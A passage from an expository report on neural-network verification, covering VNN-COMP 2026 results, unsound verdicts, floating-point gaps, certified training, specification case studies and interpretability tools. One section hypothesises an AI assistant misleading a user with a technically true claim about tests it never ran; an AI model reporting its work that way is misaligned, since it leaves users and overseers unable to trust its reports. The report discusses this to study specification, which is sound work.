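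A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect result. It received no points if it timed out or returned "unknown", and no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, which gave a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

Participants voted on which benchmarks to include in the regular track. It contained 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the other six benchmarks, with 245 instances, formed an extended track. These are the regular-track results:

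| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total | Incorrect or missing counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 1 |
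| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the regular-track instances. It also received credit for all 245 extended-track instances, for a total of 3,409 of 3,618. Of the 209 regular-track instances it did not settle, 190 came from five image-classification benchmarks.

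These percentages do not estimate how often verification would succeed on a typical network. The safeNLP benchmark alone supplies nearly a third of the regular instances, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. But the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks exclude images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, which makes the remaining ones unusually hard. Tool developers also have some influence over which benchmarks are used. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, although the results are similar on many of the others.

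SuperSimple is a basic tool that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample by following the slope of the network's output, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without ever splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods mainly help with proofs. More than half of its 1,551 verdicts came from safeNLP. It also solved 149 of 150 malware-classification instances, so that benchmark can hardly distinguish good tools from basic ones. But it proved nothing on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties.

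An AI coding agent wrote most of Vibecheck, the tool that came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. It combines most of the known techniques, including relaxation with adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a GPU. It finished 3% behind the winner and received no penalties. Their other entry, nnenum, which descends from the tool that won in 2020, came eleventh. Vibecheck still drew on expert knowledge, since Bak has worked on verifiers for years, but implementing a competitive verifier no longer takes a large team.

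### Why the number of parameters is misleading

The networks range from a few hundred parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What may vary | Instances | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of aircraft positions and speeds | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 | 200 | 123 |
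| MetaRoom | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera position or angle, very slightly | 100 | 99 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Both inputs, from −2 to 2 | 32 | 32 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 18 |

ACAS Xu is the set of 45 prototype collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested their method in 2017. Its ten properties cover whole regions of possible encounters between aircraft. Checking them originally took seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of them. This is progress on a realistic control problem, although the networks have only five inputs.

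The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGGNet16, but α,β-CROWN settled only 62% of their instances. Attention, the transformer operation that combines information from different parts of an input, multiplies varying quantities together, and straight lines enclose these products less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. In VGGNet16, when only one pixel changes, it may be clear whether most ReLUs are on or off, so a proof may need few cases. MetaRoom's input sets are also tiny, covering camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

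How hard a property is to prove also depends on the network's weights, even when the function they compute stays the same. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to prove. In a benchmark built with it from original and rewritten networks, the two leading tools settled all 120 instances and Bright settled only 82.

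Another benchmark encodes random 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. The formulas have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, and four tools solved all 100 instances. So even networks built to encode logic problems can be manageable at this size, but random formulas are not necessarily the hardest, and the difficulty may rise steeply for larger formulas.

Memory also limits the tools. The weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units alone take up about 4 gigabytes, and the verifier must also store its bounds. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin split both weights and bounds across two GPUs, they halved the peak memory, but the bounds became much looser on deep networks. Splitting only the weights kept the bounds identical and saved 34–39% of peak memory. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes took up most of the memory, so adding GPUs to hold the weights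 would not remove the main bottleneck.

### Attempts on language models

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. The properties people want to prove differ even more than the sizes. A useful requirement on a language model covers every prompt it might receive, whereas the image benchmarks cover only small changes to chosen photographs.

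The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids this problem by checking only a small classifier. A language model first converts a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network of about 4,000 parameters then sorts the sentence into one of two classes, such as whether or not it asks if the user is talking to a robot. To define each instance, the researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers. A proof covers everything in the box but not the conversion, and a new rewording could fall outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may also not correspond to any real sentence.

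Several teams tried to verify larger language models in 2026. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, a 2019 model whose small version has 124 million parameters. Its attention heads are components that weight how much each word or word fragment draws on the others. The researchers tested whether a head would still give the most weight to the same word or fragment if the numbers representing the text changed slightly. When each number could change by up to 0.0005, one head passed on all 60 prompts and another passed on only one prompt. At 0.002, all four heads they compared failed.

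These changes are too small to turn one word into another. By the team's calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest alternative word or fragment. Beyond the first layer, the method estimates the error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor, whereas a strict proof would need a guaranteed limit. The team tested 450 combinations of input and perturbation size and found no counterexample, but this doesn't prove that none exist. On the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the method certified 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples left open the possibility of certifying up to 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

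*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA's methods to language models and accepts "unknown" answers in return for scale. The team behind NeuralSAT is developing ZonoGPT, a way to represent sets of values in GPT models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaces one mechanism in a GPT-2-sized network with a short symbolic program and proves several properties of that mechanism over 1,280 fixed prompts. According to the paper, this "does not verify unmodified GPT-2". None of these projects comes close to proving a general requirement about a current language model's behaviour.

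### Wrong verdicts

Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Of the 1,135 such cases, 955 came from Agate, whose developer blames a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. Such errors are easy to catch by running the network on the supposed counterexample.

False proofs are much harder to catch, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They penalised a claimed proof only if another tool produced a valid counterexample. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of 21 image-generation instances, SobolBox was still credited with nine proofs, one more than either of the leading tools, and penalised for two other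 claimed proofs.

The vision-transformer results are also suspicious. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while no other tool managed more than 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points, which lowered every other tool's score on that benchmark. The benchmark's proposers had removed images with easily found counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 properties, far fewer than α,β-CROWN, so it may well have an error, although it may instead have a much better method for transformers.

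One remedy is to build test problems with known answers. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it, and α,β-CROWN, whose own team had proposed the benchmark, received its only regular-track penalty there. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes the opposite kind of test, in which the network is robust by construction. For instance, one part of the input can receive so much attention that small changes elsewhere cannot alter the label. Any counterexample a verifier reports for such a network must be wrong.

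### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A property proved for a neural network can fail when the network runs on a computer. Most verifiers use real-number arithmetic, while deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits and introduce a small rounding error at almost every step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the SoftSign activation function, x/(|x| + 1). With real numbers, increasing x never lowers the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, increasing x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

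That difference rarely matters on its own, but errors accumulate over many layers, and their size depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. For the 2026 competition, the organisers therefore checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. If a counterexample's output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted it received full points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise tools that had claimed a proof.

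As a result, opposite verdicts on the same instance could both earn points. On an adaptive cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one instance must have had both. The organisers' compromise is reasonable for a contest, but an engineer with such a borderline case would still need to know what the deployed network does.

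Checking the program that runs the network would address the problem directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 checks of this kind with known answers. On average, the verifiers answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, even though the largest networks had only 170,000 parameters. For now, tools that model the computer's arithmetic exactly are much less capable than those that idealise it.

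### Proofs that a separate program can check

People would not need to trust a large verifier if it produced a proof that a small, separate program could check. For the claim that y ≤ 1 in the distance network, the proof could be the two upper lines. The checker would confirm that each line lies above its ReLU between −1 and 1 and that the lines add up to 1. It wouldn't matter how the verifier found the lines, or whether a person or an AI wrote its code. For branch and bound, the proof must also show that the cases cover every allowed input, so it can become very long. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

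A checked proof must also concern the right network. Engineers often train a network in one program, then convert it to another format and verify the converted copy. The conversion can change details such as how the network handles missing or masked inputs. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining networks in Lean, a programming language with a small trusted core that checks mathematical proofs. The same definition can be used to run the network, calculate its bounds and check certificates from outside verifiers. It can also represent both real and 32-bit arithmetic, making the difference between them explicit.

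George and colleagues label TorchLean's fast GPU routines as unverified code, so a user who runs a network on a GPU must still trust that those routines match the Lean definition. That is less to trust than a whole verifier and a series of file conversions, but the part left unverified is the hardware and software that most deployed networks use.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds while a network learns. For each example, the training program bounds the network's outputs for all small changes to that example, and reduces the worst error those bounds allow. This favours weights for which simple bounds are tight. It would discourage the distance network's arrangement, because intervals do not capture that h1 and h2 cannot both be large. MTL-IBP, the method used for one of the 2026 benchmarks, combines this interval-based error with the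 error on the worst altered example that a quick search finds.

Kaulen trained six image classifiers in this way and used α,β-CROWN to test each on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The certified accuracy below is the share of images that the network labelled correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed change would alter the label.

| Images and allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
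|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 has just ten classes, and good ordinary classifiers label more than 95% of its images correctly. Certified training therefore lowers accuracy by at least ten percentage points for brightness changes of under 1%, and by nearly forty for changes of about 3%. A buyer might accept this loss for a safety-critical component with a simple task, but probably not for one where ordinary mistakes are the main danger.

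Even these networks are not always easy to verify. The wide network for changes of 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but the verifier timed out on more than twice as many of its images. If all the timed-out images were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6% and the narrower one's 72.6%. The measured difference may therefore be due more to the verifier's limits than to the networks' quality.

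### Statistical guarantees

Another way to handle large networks is to accept a guarantee with a small chance of error. NNV and n2v both offer this through conformal prediction. The tool runs the network on random inputs from the allowed set and calculates a range that should contain the output for a new random input with, say, 99.9% probability. This only requires running the network, so it works for very large ones. But one random input in a thousand may still break the property, and an attacker can search for those inputs.

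Randomized smoothing does protect against an attacker, by changing the classifier. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if the most common label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

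R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 9,940 of 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph receive the label "stop sign". The true probability of that label is then at least 0.99, with more than 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the guaranteed radius R is about 0.58. In an image with 3,072 pixel values, every value can then change at once by about 2.7/255. In one with 150,528 values, as in VGGNet16, each can change by only about 0.4/255, because small changes to more values add up to a larger total change.

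Each certified answer requires thousands of runs of the network, and accuracy usually falls because noise hides details in the image. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the labels less reliable. The guarantee applies to the noisy majority vote, not to the original network used alone. It also covers only small changes to one input at a time, so it cannot establish a global requirement such as the collision-avoidance rules in ACAS Xu.

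## Case studies of writing a desired property down

Even with a verifier that could settle any question about any network in a second, an engineer who wanted to prove that a self-driving car brakes for stop signs would still have to define a stop sign in terms of pixel values. A rule such as "these pixels are red and form an octagon" fails when the sign is further away, tilted, in shadow or half behind a branch. Anyone who could write down the definition would not need the network, a point that Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) make about stop signs in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* and Bollig makes about dogs.

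### A second network inside the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider let another network supply the missing definition. Call the car's network f, and train a separate "specification network" g whose only task is to recognise stop signs. The property is then

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

for every image x. To check it, the verifier turns both networks into one set of equations, with a variable for each unit, and searches for an image where g returns "yes" and f returns anything else. The team needed only small changes to an existing verifier, Marabou, because the equations have the same form whichever network they describe.

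A specification network can also restrict a property to realistic images. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this poorly for images unlike its training data. The property can therefore be limited to images that the autoencoder reproduces closely. When the team checked handwritten-digit classifiers, the counterexamples were often random noise without this restriction and looked much more like digits with it.

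Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with three kinds of property:

- The classifier returns a given class whenever the specification network detects it.
- The classifier is confident about realistic images.
- Two networks give nearly the same outputs.

On the digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every task except one, which ran out of time. On the traffic signs, it proved the first property for every classifier and found counterexamples to the other two in every task. The networks were tiny. For the first property, the traffic-sign classifiers had three hidden layers of 12 units and read images of 16 by 16 pixels. The team suspects that this low resolution is why the verifier could prove the property. The first property would also hold trivially if g never returned "yes", so a user should check that g detects the signs.

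The proof guarantees only that f brakes for every stop sign g detects. If g misses one real sign in a thousand, f may fail to brake for as many as one in a thousand. But the engineer can learn g's error rate only by testing g, and could have tested f in the same way. The method is more useful if many manufacturers share one g. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could provide reference networks. A regulator could then test one detector thoroughly, and each manufacturer could prove that its own network brakes whenever that detector finds a stop sign.

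If both networks fail to detect snow-covered signs, the property holds for those images and the verifier reports no violation. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data, and preferably giving it a different architecture. If g misclassifies a red umbrella as a stop sign, the specification requires the car to brake for it, and the verifier raises a false alarm when the car doesn't.

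### Audi's steering network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, faced the same problem with a network that Audi had developed. The network uses a camera image to calculate the next point a car should drive to and the direction the car should face. One desired property was that the network's output would never steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

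The team attached a small classifier to one of the network's own late layers instead of training an independent detector. People labelled images by whether the road bent right, and the classifier learned to predict the label from that layer's values. The verifier then only had to examine the classifier and the last few layers of the network. It searched for late-layer values that the classifier labelled "bends right" and that made the network steer far left.

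Many combinations of late-layer values never occur on a real road. The team therefore recorded the range of each unit's values on training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, and sometimes the range of the difference between neighbouring units. The proof assumes that values stay within these ranges, so the car needs a monitor that warns when they do not.

Under these assumptions, the team proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend. It could not prove the stricter property that the network never suggests going straight there, and suspected that the cause was a flaw in the network. For other properties, the team could not even describe the inputs. A classifier for traffic in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, perhaps because the late layers had discarded information that did not affect steering.

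The Audi method suits larger networks because the verifier does not have to analyze most of the layers. However, the classifier depends on the network it is meant to help check. If the early layers do not detect a bend, the classifier probably won't either, and the proof will not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may make mistakes. If a share γ of all images show a right-hand bend that the classifier misses, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ.

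### Properties of more than one network

The stop-sign property involves two networks. VNN-LIB, the field's standard language for stating properties, could not express such a property until recently. Most tools in the annual verification competition read VNN-LIB, but version 1.0 assumes a single network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that users worked around this by merging several networks into one file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed.

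Version 2.0 allows a query to include several networks, or several copies of one. Suppose a bank requires that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. This property, called monotonicity, compares two applicants, so the query runs the same network twice and describes a violation:

income of B ≥ income of A
all other facts about A and B are equal
score of B < score of A

If the verifier proves that no pair of applicants satisfies all three lines, the network is monotone in income. The distance network from the start of the report is not monotone in x1. With x2 = 5, raising x1 from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 4 to 3.

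A query can also compare two networks that have the same structure but different weights. An engineer who has retrained a network, or rounded its weights to save memory, can check whether the old and new outputs differ by more than 0.01 for any allowed input. If the engineer specifies in the query that the structures match, the verifier can reuse bounds from one network on the other. Queries in version 2.0 can also refer to hidden layers, as the Audi property does, and users must declare whether a verifier may treat computer arithmetic as exact.

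With these additions, the specification of Xie and colleagues can be written, but somebody still has to supply g. Even simple concepts can change when an engineer turns them into numbers. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a yes-or-no input stored as 1 or 0. Listing the two values separately creates extra cases for the verifier, so users commonly allow everything from 0 to 1. The verifier may then return a counterexample in which the input is 0.97, which is neither yes nor no.

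### Why researchers settled on local robustness

An engineer can specify local robustness with only a photograph and a distance ε, without having to define a stop sign. Cheng and colleagues say that research relies largely on such properties because they don't require anyone to describe a set of images. Cordeiro and colleagues similarly say that a specification would ideally cover exactly the inputs a network will receive in use. Because usually nobody can define that set mathematically, researchers approximate it with small regions around known examples.

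This leaves out most of what the engineer wanted. A sign seen from another angle differs from the original photograph in far more than 1% of its brightness values, so the proof does not cover it. Robustness also does not imply correctness. A classifier that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly robust, and one that mislabels a photograph may give the same wrong label after every small change to it. A robust label also does not guarantee that the car brakes. Robustness can even be the wrong requirement near the boundary between two classes, where a small change should sometimes alter the answer.

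Engineers could write more useful properties for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks because their five inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed. They could express "directly ahead and approaching" as a set of ranges for those inputs. A camera image can show the same situation, but no single pixel value corresponds to "ahead".

### "The assistant does not deceive the user"

Deception is harder to specify than a stop sign. A first attempt at ruling it out for a language-model assistant might be "The assistant never asserts something it believes to be false in order to make the user believe it."

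An assistant's inputs are all possible conversations, but a requirement not to write false statements should apply to only some of them. A user who asks for a short story or a game of bluff wants the assistant to write false statements. No known rule about sequences of words separates all such conversations from sincere questions.

An AI assistant can deceive a user with a true sentence. If it has run no tests, "None of the tests I ran failed" is true, but a user would probably conclude that the code works. A specification that forbids only false sentences would allow that statement.

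Whether "I have backed up your files" is true also depends on the state of a disk. The same reply in the same conversation can be true on one computer and false on another, so no property of the network's inputs and outputs alone can distinguish the two cases. The specification would need to describe the outside world and include a reliable way to keep that description up to date.

Finally, people would have to agree on what the words mean. "Believes" and "in order to" refer to the assistant's internal states, and it is unclear which patterns in a network would count as those states. People also disagree about whether leaving out an unwelcome fact is deception. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, describe a similar problem for ordinary programs. They treat the meaning of a request as the set of behaviours the user intends,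 and no tool can automatically check a formula against this set because only the user knows what is in it.

A second language model could judge whether the assistant's writing is deceptive, much as g recognises stop signs. But even if verifiers could handle such large models, a proof would show only that the assistant never writes anything the second model would label deceptive. The two models might well share blind spots, especially if their developers trained them on similar text.

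Developers can specify narrower requirements, such as "the assistant never marks a task as tested unless the log contains a successful test run". A program can check both the mark and the log. This would prevent one kind of deception but leave many others possible.

### Whether people can check a specification

Even a precise specification may not mean what its readers think it means. Suppose a robot must reach a flag within 30 steps without ever touching an opponent, and an engineer writes:

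F[0,30](robot is at the flag) and G[0,20](robot is not touching an opponent)

This formula is written in signal temporal logic (STL), in which F means "at some time in this interval" and G means "at every time in this interval". It allows the robot to run into an opponent at step 25, even though it looks reasonable.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people notice such gaps. They showed 62 adults a starting position in a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification of the robot's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could meet the specification. Each person judged 30 cases, with specifications written as formulas, English text or decision trees.

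The average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, compared with 33% for random guessing. Neither the English text nor the trees made a significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the text. Participants were usually right when a specification was valid, but usually wrong when it allowed the robot to lose. The second kind of error is more dangerous because it means approving an unsafe robot. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

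Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 earlier papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and found that none had tested this on people.

The same laboratory then tested a teaching method in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024). Some participants drew example paths before judging a specification, and some of these were also told whether their paths obeyed it. Accuracy was 62% without the exercise, 66% with it and 67% with feedback as well, and the differences were not significant. Participants chose between only two answers this time, so guessing would give 50%, and the results are not directly comparable with the earlier 45%. The exercise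 roughly doubled the time people took. The study analysed only about fifteen people per group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and a single session may be too short for one to appear.

Both experiments used an artificial game, and most participants had little training in logic. An experienced engineer checking a familiar system, with more at stake, might do much better. But the specifications were far simpler than those a real robot would need, so even a short, precise specification may be hard to check.

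### Specifications drafted by language models

Language models can now write specifications, which moves more of the human work from writing to checking. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These assertions were short conditions that a function's result must satisfy. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Neither experience nor English explanations improved their accuracy overall.

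One function returned the elements common to two lists, without repeats. The incorrect assertion compared the result with a list that could contain repeats, so it rejected some correct answers. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. The incorrect assertions in this study were too strict, while the dangerous specifications in the STL experiments were too permissive, and people tended to accept both kinds.

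Dai and colleagues tried to catch mistakes in specifications without human reviewers. In one of their examples, a function must return the last position at which a list's value falls, or −1 if it never falls. They sampled 30 specifications from the model Qwen3.6-Flash. Five were correct, but eight shared the mistake of always allowing −1. A majority vote would therefore choose the wrong specification. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, that specification would accept −1, although the correct answer is 1 (counting positions from zero).

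Their method builds two artificial languages in which the same requirement has to take different forms. The model writes the specification separately in each, and the method accepts it only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. The share of accepted specifications that were correct was 12% higher than with the best alternative on one set of programming problems and 43% higher on another. The team used small, cheap models, so stronger ones may make fewer mistakes. But two versions can be equivalent and still differ from what the user wanted, particularly if the request was ambiguous.

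Other tools involve the user. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a system that translates generated STL formulas back into English so the user can check them. This may help people who cannot read the symbols, but in the capture-the-flag experiment, English versions did not make people more accurate. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs and Test Oracles* (2026), seven students completed verification tasks faster and more successfully with a drafting tool. However, the tasks came with tests that only a correct specification would pass, so someone had already decided what the programs should do.

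*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) instead describes a method in which people label example runs as acceptable or not. Each label rules out every candidate formula that is inconsistent with it, so a person can specify a behaviour without reading or writing any logic. For a self-driving car, a passenger could label recorded drives. But the learned formula would still need terms such as "stop sign ahead", and some system would have to determine from the camera image whether they apply.

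## Experiments on reading and auditing trained networks

A network that reliably brakes for stop signs must distinguish images with a stop sign from images without one. Some pattern in its internal activity therefore probably corresponds to "stop sign ahead", the term that engineers cannot write down. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such patterns, mostly in language models. They can check a proposed explanation by comparing it with what the network computes, or by hiding something in a network and seeing whether investigators find it.

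### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers twice. Attention first brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. Researchers usually call the hidden units of the MLPs neurons. The obvious way to interpret a model is to collect, for each neuron, the texts that activate it strongly and look for what they have in common.

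Early attempts to interpret individual neurons had little success. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a well-known neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

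Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a network has only two internal numbers for three concepts. It can give each concept a direction, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, a later layer multiplies the two numbers by the concept's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. If only A is present, the numbers are (1, 0), and the readings are correctly 1 for A and zero for B and C. If A and B are both present, the numbers are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and zero for C, because A and B interfere and halve each other's readings. The arrangement works well if concepts rarely occur together, but a person who looks at only one of the two numbers cannot tell which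 concepts are present.

Longer lists of numbers can contain many more directions that are nearly at right angles, which keeps the interference small. However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If a network stores two concepts in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both numbers respond to both concepts, even though there are as many numbers as concepts and the directions are at right angles, so they do not interfere.

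### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and circuit tracing

If concepts correspond to directions and not to neurons, researchers can train a second network to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder takes a list of internal numbers h, converts it into a much longer list of features f, and tries to rebuild h from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training typically minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the features. The penalty pushes most features to zero for each input. One autoencoder for GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 24,576 features. Another language model writes a label for each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

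An autoencoder for the three-concept network could use A, B and C as the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec, with zero biases. For h = (1, 0), it returns f = (1, 0, 0) and rebuilds h exactly. When A and B are both present, it returns f = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and ĥ = (0.25, 0.43), half of h. The right features are active, but their values are too low. Real autoencoders also make errors, so their features describe the model only approximately.

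In 2023, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reported splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Human raters found the features easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

These features show what information is present at one point in the model but not how the model computes it. A single feature usually combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that tracing features through an MLP can therefore produce a circuit too large to study. They use a transcoder instead, which has the same equations as a sparse autoencoder but is trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

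Anthropic (2025) described its method as identifying features and then tracing the circuits that connect them. Researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders and run the model on one prompt. They then hold the attention weights and the set of active features fixed, which makes the rest of the calculation linear. The influence of one feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the weights that connect them. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", this method found features for Dallas that activated features for Texas, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". Researchers can test this account by suppressing the Texas features and checking whether the answer changes to another state's capital.

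Several results raise doubts about what the features represent. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* cites two of them. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights received interpretability scores similar to those trained on real ones. Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one direction that made a model do four different tasks when added to its internal numbers at four different strengths. If a direction stood for one concept, adding more of it should only strengthen that concept.

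### Features that change when a sentence is reworded

A useful explanation should still hold when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff tested this on five open-weight models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They replaced a single word with a synonym, replaced every content word before a chosen word, or had a language model rephrase the whole sentence, and then compared the 20 most active features before and after.

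They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If s of the 20 features appear in both lists, the index is s/(40 − s), so an index of 0.5 means that about 13 are shared. The table gives the index for the layer with the lowest overlap.

| Model and reading tool | One synonym | All synonyms | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
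| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
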